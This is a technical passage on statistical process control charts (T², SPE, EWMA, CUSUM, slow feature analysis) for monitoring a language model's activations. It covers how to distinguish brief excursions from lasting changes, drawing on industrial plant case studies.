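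Kernel density estimation smooths the same data. The operator places a small bell curve on each held-out T² value, adds the curves to estimate the density, and sets the limit at the point with 0.5% of the area to its right. *Dynamic probabilistic predictable feature analysis for multivariate temporal process monitoring* (2021) sets its limits this way, and so does *An improved mixture of probabilistic PCA for nonlinear data-driven process monitoring* (2020), because process variables are rarely normal in practice. The limit depends on the width of the bell curves. If they are too narrow, the density is lumpy and individual observations can shift the limit substantially. If they are too wide, the limit is too high. Beyond the largest observed value, the estimate depends only on the shape of the last few curves, so this method can't make up for missing data about rare events.

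A held-out limit is probably the safer default for a language model, because the shape of the distribution is unknown. Traffic is plentiful, so the main drawback is the time needed to check that the held-out period was healthy.

 Traffic is plentiful, so the main cost is the time it takes to check that the held-out period was healthy.

### The limit for SPE

SPE needs its own limit, because a sum of raw squares doesn't follow a standard chi-squared distribution. A common approximation stretches a chi-squared distribution until its mean and variance match those of SPE in healthy data. If these are $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, the limit is

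$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\;\chi^2_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\frac{2\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_{\varepsilon}(h)$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $h$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example of 3,000 omitted directions, where SPE averages 30, the limit for a rate of 0.005 is about 32, so the fault that added only 1 would usually pass.

Another approximation, by Jackson and Mudholkar, calculates the limit from the variances of the omitted components. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components*, chose it because it came closest to the intended false alarm rate in their first simulations. The limit was still too high. On independent data with five variables, the SPE chart ran for an average of 489 observations before a false alarm, compared with a target of about 370. The SPE limit can also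 be set from held-out data, which would correct this kind of error.

### How many false alarms to expect

At a false alarm rate of 0.005, a chart with one observation a minute, or 1,440 a day, raises about 7 false alarms a day. Some designs use two limits. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) sets a warning limit at 95% and an alarm limit at 99%. At one observation a minute, healthy traffic would cross the warning limit about 72 times a day and the alarm limit about 14 times.

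Each additional chart adds false alarms. Running T² and SPE together at a false alarm rate of 0.005 each gives up to 14 false alarms a day, and a separate T² chart for each of 32 layers would give about 230. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, uses five charts, one for each phase of a test. If those charts were independent and each had a rate of 0.005, about 2.5% of healthy transmissions would fail at least one. The usual solution is to choose the overall rate first and give each chart a smaller one, which is how *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) sets the limits for its T² and SPE charts.

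A higher control limit produces fewer false alarms but misses more events. To get one false alarm a week on the two-component chart, the operator would have to raise the limit from 10.75 to about 18.9. A departure of four standard deviations along one component, which has a T² of 16, would then no longer raise an alarm.

### Observations that resemble their neighbours

All these limits assume independent observations, but a language model's activations will be autocorrelated because traffic at 10:01 resembles traffic at 10:00.

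On a chart of single observations, autocorrelation makes false alarms arrive in bursts, though it need not change their average number per day if the reference period is long enough to cover the slow variation. If a chart has one component and its score has a correlation of 0.9 from one minute to the next, a healthy observation above the limit is followed by another nearly half the time, compared with one time in 200 for independent data. Such a burst looks just like a short excursion, although nothing has happened.

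Bursts also lengthen the average wait for the first false alarm, which probably explains much of what Vanhatalo and Kulahci found in their simulations of PCA charts. With two variables, a reference set of 500 and no fault present, the T² chart took an average of 402 observations to give a false alarm when the data were independent, 573 when both variables had an autocorrelation of 0.9, and 902 when one had 0.9 and the other −0.9. Real shifts also took longer to detect. A shift of one standard deviation in one variable took an average of 6 observations to detect in independent data and 40 when both variables had an autocorrelation of 0.9.

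The covariance estimate matters even more. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart* (Vanhatalo and Kulahci, 2015) compares two estimates, again with a target run length of 370. With mild autocorrelation, a chart using the ordinary covariance ran for an average of 429 healthy observations before a false alarm, but one using successive differences ran for only 46. Neighbouring observations are similar, so their differences understate how much healthy data vary over a longer period.

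Ignoring autocorrelation causes too many false alarms on a chart of batch averages. If successive readings of a score have a correlation of 0.7 that decays geometrically with lag, the average of 15 readings has 4.6 times the variance it would have if they were independent. A one-component chart that ignored this would flag about 19% of healthy batches instead of 0.5%. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, simulated such charts and found that false alarms rose sharply with autocorrelation. They derived the correct covariance of the batch average, which restores the intended rate of one false alarm per 370 batches.

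That correction has a cost in sensitivity. With three variables that have independent noise and batches of three readings, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues shifted every variable by the same amount, measured in standard deviations of the noise that enters at each step. The average number of batches until an alarm was:

| Autocorrelation | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 58.4 | 6.9 |
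| 0.7 | 154.4 | 35.8 |

Another option is to predict each observation from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which are independent if the prediction model is right. Vanhatalo and Kulahci found this the best method overall, but Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found it consistently slower to raise an alarm than charting the original data. In one of their comparisons, with two variables and a shift of 1, it took an average of 228 batches, against 95 for the original data. Much of the disagreement may arise because Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues shifted all variables equally, a case in which Vanhatalo and Kulahci also found prediction errors less effective.

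Charting prediction errors also makes it harder to tell short events from lasting ones. With an autocorrelation of 0.7, a lasting shift of 10 produces a first error of 10, but later predictions include 7 of that shift, so later errors average only 3. The start of a new regime therefore looks much like a spike. An operator who wants to see how long a departure lasts should keep a chart of the original scores, with limits fitted to autocorrelated data.

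### What an alarm leaves out, and contribution plots

On the two-component chart, suppose one observation has scores (8, 0) and another has scores (0, 4). The first has a T² of $8^2/4 = 16$ and the second a T² of $4^2/1 = 16$. Both exceed the limit of 10.75 by the same amount, but they lie in perpendicular directions.

A contribution plot recovers this information by splitting T² into parts. The simplest version shows one bar per component, of height $t_a^2/\lambda_a$. The bars are 16 and 0 for the first observation, and 0 and 16 for the second. The bars are the same for (−8, 0) and (8, 0), so the sign of each score is needed to show its direction.

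Plant engineers usually want to know which sensor is responsible, so they split T² by original variable instead. The contribution of coordinate $j$ is

$$c_j = (x_j-\bar{x}_j)\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{t_a}{\lambda_a}\,p_{aj},$$

where $p_{aj}$ is the weight of coordinate $j$ in component $a$. These contributions add up to T². For SPE, the contribution of a coordinate is the square of the part that the retained components fail to reproduce. Nonlinear versions of PCA have no such simple split, and *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026) instead measures how fast SPE changes when one variable changes. It also reports the uncertainty of each contribution, which helps when two bars have similar heights.

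Splitting T² by coordinate can lose the direction again. Suppose the first component is the sum of two coordinates and the second is their difference, each scaled to unit length. Each coordinate then contributes 8 to T² for both of the observations with scores (8, 0) and (0, 4), even though both coordinates rise in the first observation, while one rises and the other falls in the second.

A coordinate can also have a large contribution when the fault didn't affect it. In the two-coordinate example from the start, with a correlation of 0.8 and one retained component, suppose a fault moves the first coordinate to 3 and leaves the second at its mean of 0. The retained component reproduces this point as (1.5, 1.5), so the errors are 1.5 and −1.5. Both coordinates therefore contribute 2.25 to SPE and look the same on the plot, although only the first one moved.

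Language models pose a further difficulty because an activation's coordinates have no labels, whereas a plant sensor might be the thermometer on a particular reactor. The operator will probably learn more from the component bars and a sample of the requests with the most extreme scores on the component responsible. These can suggest what changed, but establishing the cause takes evidence from outside the chart.

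### Reading T² and SPE together

A high T² with a normal SPE indicates that the scores are extreme but the coordinates still move together as they did in the reference. A high SPE indicates that those relationships no longer hold. If both are high, the observation has an extreme score and a part that the retained components can't reproduce.

Each combination can come from a fault or from a legitimate change, as these invented examples show:

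| T² | SPE | Possible fault | Possible legitimate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | A client bug resends every conversation twice, so prompts are much longer than usual. | Before a tax deadline, far more users than usual ask about tax. |
| Normal | High | A faulty processor disturbs directions that healthy data hardly use. | Chemists start pasting in a notation that the reference never contained. |
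| High | High | An update corrupts the text around every prompt. | The operator installs a planned new version of the model. |

Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020) note in *Monitoring multimode processes* that a plant's operating modes change with raw materials and product specifications, and can differ in covariance as well as in mean. Switching to a new product may therefore raise SPE even when the plant is running as intended.

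The number of components the operator kept also affects what counts as familiar. In the earlier two-point example, dropping the second component moved Q's whole deviation from T² to SPE. Vanhatalo and Kulahci found a related problem in their five-variable PCA simulations. They shifted correlated variables in opposite directions, which SPE should detect quickly. In one case they kept four components, so SPE depended on the fifth alone. The shifts nearly cancelled out along that component, and detection was much slower.

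### Why the first observation can't reveal duration

Suppose something adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activations from time $t_0$ onward. In one case it stops after a single observation, and in the other it continues for a year. If $h_t$ is the activation that healthy operation would have produced, the chart receives

$$x_{t_0} = h_{t_0} + \delta$$

in both cases. The observations before $t_0$ are the same as well. T², SPE, the scores and every contribution are calculated from these values, so they have the same distribution whether the departure is a spike or the start of a new regime. Autocorrelation doesn't change this, because the history that influences $h_{t_0}$ is also the same.

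For normal data with known parameters, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues give the distribution of T² after a shift as a noncentral chi-squared. It depends only on the number of variables and the size of the shift relative to the covariance, so how long a shift lasts doesn't affect the chance that its first observation raises an alarm. On the two-component chart, that chance is about 80% for a shift of (8, 0).

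This argument compares departures of the same size and direction. If an operator's records show that nearly all past alarms with a T² above 1,000 were brief hardware faults, another alarm above 1,000 is probably a brief fault too. The operator is inferring duration from the records, and the inference fails when a new regime produces an equally large T².

Averaging over a minute doesn't help either, because if requests arrive evenly, a ten-second departure shifts the average as much as one a sixth as large that lasts the whole minute. The individual requests within that minute could separate the two, but only because they form a sequence of observations, which rules for telling short departures from lasting ones need.

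## Telling a short excursion from a lasting change

The operator must choose a boundary between short and lasting departures, such as 30 observations. The monitor must then detect, despite ordinary scatter, whether a departure ended before that boundary. The examples here use a two-component chart and independent, normally distributed data. The chart's T² limit of 10.6 gives one false alarm per 200 healthy observations on average. Distances are Mahalanobis distances, so a departure at distance 4 has a T² of 16 before scatter is added.

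### Several alarms in a row

The simplest rule is to wait until T² has exceeded its limit several times in a row. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses this rule in a simulated chemical plant where language model agents respond to faults. Its PCA monitor reads 42 measurements and controller outputs every 30 seconds and confirms a fault once T² or SPE has exceeded its limit three times in a row. In test runs, it confirmed a biased pressure sensor after 1 minute, a loss of cooling after 1.5 minutes and a failed reflux pump after 2 minutes. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault in a vent valve that gradually lost capacity.

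If nobody intervenes, the simulated plant shuts down about seven minutes after the pump failure starts. Two minutes of confirmation therefore uses more than a quarter of the time available to respond.

Three exceedances show only that a deviation has lasted about a minute, not that it is a fault. The simulator also produces ordinary disturbances that could easily outlast three readings, such as a 15-minute step in cooling-water temperature. To allow for these, Vyas and Mercangöz include runs with such disturbances in the reference data and set the T² limit at 67.9 instead of the theoretical 42.1. The reference data therefore determine which disturbances are acceptable, while the three-exceedance rule filters out isolated readings.

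If observations are independent, the rule almost eliminates false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per observation, three in a row occur about once in 8 million observations, or once in 15 years on a chart with one observation a minute. Autocorrelation removes most of this protection. With one component and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring minutes, healthy traffic would produce a run of three several times a week.

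The rule also misses small lasting changes. If every observation shifts by distance 1, each has a 2.4% chance of exceeding the limit, so the first alarm takes 42 observations on average and the first run of three takes about 75,000. Lowering the limit to 3.4 restores the average of one false confirmation per 200 observations and cuts the average wait for a run of three after the shift to 40 observations. But healthy observations then exceed the limit 18% of the time, so about 9% of isolated spikes will have enough neighbouring observations above the limit to complete a run of three.

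### Averages over a moving window

An average over the latest $m$ observations is better at detecting small shifts. As with the batches described earlier, its T² is $m$ times the squared distance of the average from the centre. A one-point spike at distance 4 moves the average by $4/m$ and contributes $16/m$, while a lasting shift at distance 1 contributes $m$ once it fills the window. With $m=10$, the spike contributes 1.6 and the shift 10. With $m=30$, the gap widens to about 0.5 against 30, but the shift takes 30 observations to fill the window.

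The best window depends on how long the change lasts, which the operator doesn't know in advance. Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues (2026), in *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series*, avoid the choice by searching over every window length. With $n$ reference observations and $k$ new ones, their statistic is

$$\max_{1\le b\le k}\ \frac{\Big\lVert \sum_{i=k-b+1}^{k}(x_i-\bar{x})\Big\rVert_{\infty}}{b^{\beta}\,(n+k)^{1-\beta}\,n^{-1/2}},\qquad 0\le\beta<\tfrac12 .$$

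The numerator adds up the latest $b$ departures and takes the largest coordinate in absolute value. The denominator keeps long windows from scoring higher just because they add more terms, and a larger $\beta$ favours short windows. Unlike T², the statistic is designed to detect a change in a few coordinates, which need not change at the same time, so it is less suited to a small shift spread over many coordinates.

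### The multivariate EWMA

A moving window gives an observation full weight and then drops it entirely. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) instead lets its influence fade. Starting from $z_0=0$, it updates a vector

$$z_t=(1-w)\,z_{t-1}+w\,(x_t-\bar{x}),$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The chart then plots

$$M_t=\frac{2-w}{w}\;z_t^{\top}S^{-1}z_t ,$$

which is T² for the running average. The factor in front is there because an average varies less than a single observation. If $w=1$, the chart has no memory and $M_t$ is the ordinary T².

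In *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Knoth (2018) gives a limit of 8.64 for $M_t$ with two components, a weight of 0.1 and a run length of 200. Suppose, ignoring scatter, that one observation jumps to distance 4 and the next returns to normal. The jump gives a T² of 16, well above its limit of 10.6. The running average moves by only 0.4, so $M_t = 19\times 0.4^2 = 3.0$, which is below 8.64.

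With a lasting shift at distance 1, the result is the other way round. Most observations stay below the T² limit, but the running average approaches distance 1 and $M_t$ settles near 19. For other sizes of lasting shift, the average number of observations until an alarm is:

| Distance of shift | T² chart | EWMA chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 116 | 28 |
| 1 | 42 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

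The EWMA's advantage at small distances grows with the number of components. With ten components, Knoth finds that T² takes an average of 92.5 observations to detect a shift at distance 1, while the EWMA takes 15.9.

The best weight depends on the size of the shift. For a single variable and a run length of 500, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) recommends a weight of 0.12 to 0.15 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.66 to 0.70 for a shift of three. A small weight makes the chart slow to react when its average is on the opposite side of the centre from the shift.

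### CUSUM and the cost of fewer false alarms

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds departures up instead of averaging them. It subtracts a fixed allowance $k$ at each step, so that ordinary scatter doesn't accumulate. In the multivariate version by Ronald Crosier,

$$u_t=s_{t-1}+x_t-\bar{x},\qquad c_t=\sqrt{u_t^{\top}S^{-1}u_t},$$

$$s_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c_t\le k,\\ (1-k/c_t)\,u_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

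and the chart alarms when the Mahalanobis length of $s_t$ passes a limit. The usual allowance is half the distance of the shift the operator wants to catch. *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance* (2022) lists this chart beside Hotelling's as one designed to detect shifts in all directions.

With an allowance of 0.5, and ignoring scatter, a spike at distance 4 raises the sum to 3.5, which falls back to zero over the next seven observations. A lasting shift at distance 1 adds 0.5 at every observation, so the sum keeps growing. The last time the sum was zero roughly marks when the change began, which helps in measuring its duration. *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (1992), which introduced the multivariate EWMA, reports similar run lengths for the two charts, so they detect changes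 at about the same speed.

Charts with memory also cope much better with a demand for fewer false alarms. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, gives the delay of a CUSUM as approximately

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I}$$

when the run length $\gamma$ between false alarms is long. Here $I$ is the information each observation provides about the change, which is $d^2/2$ for a shift of distance $d$ in normal data. For distance 1 and a run length of 200, the formula gives 10.6 observations. If the operator will accept only one false alarm a week on a chart with one observation a minute, it gives 18.4. On the T² chart, the same tightening raises the average delay from 42 observations to about 920. The formula assumes that the chart's designer knows what the changed data look like, so real delays will be longer.

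### Running both charts

An operator who runs the T² and EWMA charts together can read duration from the combination:

| T² chart | EWMA chart | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| One or two alarms | Below its limit | Short and large |
| Mostly quiet | Stays above its limit | Lasting and small |
| Keeps alarming | Stays above its limit | Lasting and large |
| Quiet | Below its limit | No departure, or one too small and short to see |

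Lucas and Saccucci describe a combined chart of this kind for a single variable, intended to protect against both large and small shifts.

A single very large spike can look like a lasting change. The EWMA crosses its limit after one observation beyond distance 6.7, where T² is about 45. A corrupted request with a T² of 400 would push $M_t$ to 76 and keep it above the limit for 11 observations in all. One solution is to cap the distance before updating the average, for example by shrinking any departure beyond distance 4 to 4 without changing its direction. Ignoring scatter, a single spike then raises $M_t$ to 3.0 at most, while a lasting departure beyond distance 4 still crosses the limit at its second observation. Lucas and Saccucci also studied an EWMA that resists occasional outliers.

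Autocorrelation is a more serious problem, as it is for batch averages. With the same correlation of 0.7, the running average has 4.4 times the variance that the formula assumes, so healthy traffic would be above the limit of 8.64 more than a third of the time. Raising the limit in proportion would put it at about 38, twice the level at which the statistic settles after a shift of distance 1. Detecting such a shift would then require a smaller weight and a longer wait.

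Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, offer a version that remains valid under any autocorrelation. They replace each observation with its p-value, the probability of an observation at least as extreme in healthy operation, and take an exponentially weighted average. Doubling that average makes it a valid p-value again. The chart can be slow to signal a change. With a weight of 0.1, if the average is 0.5 when a change begins and every later p-value is practically zero, the doubled average takes 51 observations to fall below 0.005. Other averages they allow give small p-values more influence, so they would react sooner to a change but also more strongly to a single spike.

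### A lasting engine fault that looked like one alarm

In *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*, Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar (2026) give a real example of how the T² chart can mislead about duration. They monitored the air-to-fuel ratio in a diesel engine while the engine cleaned its exhaust catalyst. Each observation was a set of curves recorded over two seconds. They applied two pairs of T² and SPE charts to 20 observations that all contained the same fault.

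On the charts that treated each observation separately, T² crossed its limit once and SPE never did. The charts with memory reduced the weight of past observations by 5% at each step. On these charts, T² crossed its limit at the tenth faulty observation and kept rising until the last one.

Anyone who relied on the first pair would probably have recorded a brief disturbance, or ignored it. At a run length of 100, even a healthy sequence of 20 observations has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, though, because the charts with memory tracked how the ratio depended on other engine variables, while the others tracked errors in predicting it. It also used only one sequence, and part of each healthy curve came from a fitted model. Forcina and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with many more runs. The advantage of the charts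 with memory was largest for small and moderate shifts and narrowed as shifts grew.

### Fitting the shape of a departure

Another approach is to fit alternative shapes to a score after an alarm and see which explains it best. Time-series analysts commonly use three. An outlier affects one observation, a temporary change starts at full size and fades, and a level shift stays. If the departure begins at time $t_0$ with size $\omega$, the shapes are

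$$\omega\,\mathbf{1}[t=t_0],\qquad \omega\,\rho^{\,t-t_0}\ \ (t\ge t_0),\qquad \omega\,\mathbf{1}[t\ge t_0],$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction that remains after each step, often set at 0.7. A temporary change might occur when a server restarts and takes several minutes to work through its backlog.

For each shape, the analyst finds the $\omega$ that fits best and calculates how much it reduces the sum of squares. Suppose a score, measured in its own standard deviations, reads 4.2, 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and −0.2 from the first alarm onward. The reductions are:

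| Observations used | Outlier | Temporary change | Level shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 4.2 |

After one observation, the shapes fit equally well because they differ only in what follows. After five, the outlier clearly fits best. If the score had instead stayed at 4 for all five, the level shift would have reduced the sum of squares by 80 and the outlier by only 16.

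This method also estimates the size and sign of the departure along each component. It works best on isolated events with a clear start. If the scores are autocorrelated, the analyst also has to model the correlation, because otherwise slow random wandering can look like a level shift.

### Statistics designed for short changes

Most change-detection theory assumes that a change is permanent and minimizes the average detection delay. Average delay is a poor target when the event may end before the alarm. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) instead maximizes the probability of an alarm within the first $\xi$ observations of a change, for a given run length between false alarms. In its model, the process can return to normal and change again several times.

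If $\xi=1$, the best rule uses only the latest observation. It alarms when the likelihood ratio $L_t$, the observation's likelihood after a change divided by its likelihood in healthy operation, exceeds a fixed limit. If the size of the departure is known and every direction is equally likely, this ratio rises with T², so the best rule is the T² chart, which justifies using the chart to catch events that last one observation.

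For a longer window, the best rule combines the recent evidence:

$$R_t=\sum_{j=t-\xi+1}^{t}\ \prod_{i=j}^{t}L_i .$$

Each product measures the evidence that the change began at time $j$ and has continued until now. If $\xi=3$ and the latest likelihood ratios, from oldest to newest, are 2, 3 and 4, the statistic is $4+3\times4+2\times3\times4=40$. Observations older than the window drop out. The exact rule compares $R_t$ with a limit that depends on the last few likelihood ratios, because waiting for one more observation is sometimes worthwhile.

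This rule improves the chance of catching a short excursion, but it doesn't identify one as short. Tajer and Heydari count an alarm in the first $\xi$ observations as a success whether the change then ends or lasts forever. They also assume independent observations and a known distribution after the change, but the operator of a language model will rarely know in advance what distribution the next fault will produce.

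### How long to wait

If the boundary between a short excursion and a lasting change is 30 observations, the monitor must wait for 30 observations before it can classify a departure as lasting, however large the departure is. The boundary also sets the shortest regime that the monitor can recognize. If the boundary is an hour, a legitimate new pattern of use that lasts 40 minutes will always count as a short excursion.

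For small departures, scatter imposes a wait of its own. Suppose the operator decides by checking whether the EWMA is above its limit a set number of observations after a departure begins. The chance that it is above the limit is:

| Observations since the start | Lasting shift at distance 1 | One-point spike at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 10 | 53% | 3% |
| 20 | 85% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 92% | 1.4% |

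Deciding at the first observation would be misleading, because the spike is far more likely than the lasting shift to put the EWMA over its limit. The check is fairly reliable after 20 observations. Waiting beyond 30 gains little because older observations barely affect an EWMA with this weight, so detecting smaller shifts requires a smaller weight as well as more time.

Some departures end before either chart signals. Ignoring scatter, five observations at distance 1 raise the EWMA to only 3.2, about as high as the single spike does. The T² chart has an 11% chance of an alarm during those five observations. An operator's list of short excursions will therefore contain mostly large ones and be an incomplete record of brief faults.

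It makes sense to save the affected requests for inspection at the first alarm, since the evidence may soon disappear, but the operator should make permanent changes to the monitor only after the waiting period.

### Repeated bursts

A fault can be intermittent and still last for weeks. If a failing component displaces one observation in every ten by a distance of 4, the T² chart flags about 80% of these bursts, and each looks like a separate short excursion. Without scatter, the EWMA would rise to 7.2 after each burst and fall to 1.1 before the next, staying below its limit of 8.64.

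Counting alarms makes the pattern visible. In 200 observations, healthy traffic produces one alarm on average, while this fault produces about 17. Nguyen and Wang show how to calibrate such counts. At a false alarm rate of 0.005, the average wait for the third false alarm is at least 600 observations if the rate holds regardless of what happened before, and at least about 300 if observations can depend on one another in any way.

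The operator also needs a rule for when an excursion has ended. Tajer and Heydari treat two episodes as separate if a single healthy observation comes between them. Under that rule, the bursts never count as a lasting change. If the operator instead requires 20 observations without an alarm before closing an event, most of the bursts merge into one long event, which better describes a component that needs replacing. But this rule also merges unrelated faults that occur close together.

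### Slow drift

A slow drift has no obvious start from which to measure duration. If a score moves by 0.01 standard deviations at each observation, the EWMA crosses its limit after about 75 observations, ignoring scatter. By then the change has lasted longer than a boundary of 30 observations. Fitting a level shift would place a single jump somewhere along the slope and give a misleading start time.

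Daily cycles also look like drift. If the mix of users changes gradually through the evening and returns by morning, the departure may last 700 one-minute observations and then end. An operator who treats any departure longer than an hour as a lasting change would mislabel this one every night. The operator can instead compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days, or set the cutoff at more than a day. Chemical engineers use slow feature analysis, which separates how fast a process is changing from its current state.

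### A fault on a few servers

The size and apparent duration of a departure can depend on how the operator groups the data. Suppose a service spreads its traffic evenly over 100 servers, and two of them develop a fault that displaces every request they handle by distance 5. On a chart that plots each request separately, nearly all the affected requests raise an alarm, but healthy requests from other servers usually come between them, so most alarms look like isolated spikes. A rule that requires three alarms in a row would almost never confirm the fault.

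On a chart of minute averages, with 100 requests a minute, the same fault moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations of a single request. An average of 100 independent requests varies a tenth as much as a single request, so this is a lasting shift at distance 1. The T² chart takes about 42 minutes to detect it, and the EWMA chart takes about ten. A group of new customers whose requests make up 2% of traffic could produce exactly the same shift for just as long.

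If the operator records which server handled each request and charts the servers separately, the two faulty ones show a large, continuous departure. The rule of three alarms in a row is then met after only three or four of their requests. With 100 charts, the operator also has to raise the limits to keep false alarms down.

The method of Bastian and colleagues suits this arrangement because it can treat each server's average score as a separate coordinate, estimate which coordinates have changed, and continue monitoring the rest after the first alarm. They applied it to California wildfires, whose air pollution reached different measuring stations at different times. If an operator installed a faulty software update on one server after another, the fault would spread in a similar way and would look like slow drift on a chart of the whole service.

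## How industrial plants judge a lasting change

Duration alone can't show whether an operator would accept a change, so process engineers have also looked at how a plant behaves after it leaves its old operating point. They take the change to be under control if the plant is as steady at the new point as it was at the old one, and to be a fault if the plant keeps moving in unfamiliar ways. *Concurrent monitoring of operating condition deviations and process dynamics anomalies* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into a set of charts using slow feature analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that change most slowly.

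### Finding the slowest directions

PCA ignores the order of the reference observations, so shuffling them would not change the components. Slow feature analysis depends on that order, and it has three steps.

The first step, called whitening, divides each principal component score by its standard deviation:

$$z_t=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(x_t-\bar{x}).$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, and $\Lambda$ contains their variances. Every direction now has variance 1, and the squared length of $z_t$ is T² computed with all components. The second step calculates the covariance matrix of the differences between consecutive observations, $z_t-z_{t-1}$. The third step finds the principal directions of that matrix and sorts them from the smallest variance to the largest. The coordinate along the first direction is the slowest feature, $s_1$, and its differences have variance $\omega_1$.

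If neighbouring values of a feature have correlation $r$, then $\omega=2(1-r)$, which is 0.1 when $r=0.95$ and 2 when the values are independent.

The engineer keeps the $M$ slowest features and charts two statistics:

$$T^2=\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_{i,t}^2,\qquad S^2=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{(s_{i,t}-s_{i,t-1})^2}{\omega_i}.$$

S² is the T² calculation applied to differences. It measures whether the plant is moving faster than it did in the reference period, regardless of where it is. A second pair of charts does the same for the remaining, faster features, which contain mostly noise. Li, Zhao and Huang (2018) choose $M$ in *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* by keeping the features that vary more slowly than the fastest of the original measurements.

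Four invented events would produce these readings for one slow feature with an $\omega$ of 0.1, ignoring ordinary scatter. Both charts have a limit of 7.9 at a false alarm rate of 0.005.

| Values of the feature | T² | S² |
|---|---|---|
| Spike: 3, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 90, 90, 0, 0 |
| Step: 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 90, 0, 0, 0 |
| Step that never settles: 3, 5, 3, 5 | 9, 25, 9, 25 | 90, 40, 40, 40 |
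| Oscillation near the centre: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 40, 40, 40 |

T² never crosses its limit during the oscillation, so S² is useful even to an operator who has no interest in new regimes. The spike raises two S² alarms, one when the feature jumps and one when it returns, so a rule that waits for two S² alarms in a row would not filter out single bad readings.

Such a rule would still reduce false alarms in healthy data, by an amount that depends on the feature. If each S² reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, two in a row will occur about once in 10,000 readings for a very slow feature. They will occur about once in 1,000 readings for a feature whose values are independent, because neighbouring differences share an observation.

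### Why feedback makes the rule work

If the charts show T² staying high while S² rises and then returns to normal, the plant is under control at a new operating point. If both stay high, there is a fault.

It relies on the plant's controllers. Suppose a reactor's cooling water becomes warmer. The reactor starts to heat up, so a controller opens the cooling valve further until the temperature returns to its set-point, the value the operator has chosen. The valve then stays further open than before, which keeps T² high. But temperatures and flows again fluctuate as they used to, so S² returns to normal. If the disturbance is too large or too erratic for the controller, the valve and the temperature keep moving, so S² stays high.

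Shang, Yang and Huang argue in a 2018 follow-up, *A Systematic Approach to Dynamic Monitoring of Industrial Processes*, that once S² has recovered, the remaining T² alarms are superfluous and the operator can remove them. This assumes that the operator would accept any change the controllers can handle.

### A simulated plant and a power station

Shang and colleagues tried the method in two case studies and reported that it can distinguish normal changes in operating conditions from real faults.

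The 2018 follow-up and Li and colleagues both used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a whole chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper. Researchers have used it for decades to compare monitoring methods. It includes 21 numbered disturbances, and the standard data have one sample every three minutes.

Disturbance 4 is a step in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. In the 2018 follow-up, T² stayed high, while S² quickly returned to normal after the controllers briefly adjusted. Disturbance 1, a change in the ratio of two feeds, began at sample 160, and S² returned to normal only around sample 400, twelve hours later. Until then the charts looked as they would for a fault, so the rule is little help to an operator who needs to act within an hour.

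Disturbance 5 is a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. The controllers return the separator's temperature to normal in about ten hours, but the water stays warm and its flow remains at a new level. Li and colleagues found that ordinary PCA no longer detected the change after sample 200, so someone relying on the PCA charts would have recorded a ten-hour excursion. The T² of the slow features stayed above its limit to the end, matching the disturbance's actual duration. Slow feature analysis probably does better because it whitens every direction first, while PCA leaves low-variance directions out of its T².

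In disturbance 10, one feed's temperature varies at random and the stripper's steam valve keeps reacting, so S² should stay high. In a test by Li and colleagues, it did for most of the run, but it fell below the limits at many samples between the 200th and the 400th. An operator who looked at the charts during those ten hours could have concluded that the plant was back under control.

Li and colleagues address this by dividing the measurements into groups that move together, charting each group, and then charting the whole plant using the groups' slow features. With this method, the plant-wide charts stayed above their limits during disturbance 10, and the group charts showed the trouble starting around the stripper and spreading. On healthy test data, every chart raised false alarms less than 6% of the time, with limits set at 95%. At one sample every three minutes, a 5% rate means 24 false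 alarms a day on each chart, so a test for a return to normal can't require alarms to stop completely.

Another test used data from a 1,000-megawatt power station, with 159 variables. During a planned change of operating state, T² alarms persisted, but S² alarms stopped after about 300 samples. During a real fault in the condenser's cooling water, both kinds of alarm persisted. The rule classified both events correctly, but one change and one fault are too few to estimate an error rate for real plants.

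### Faults that settle down

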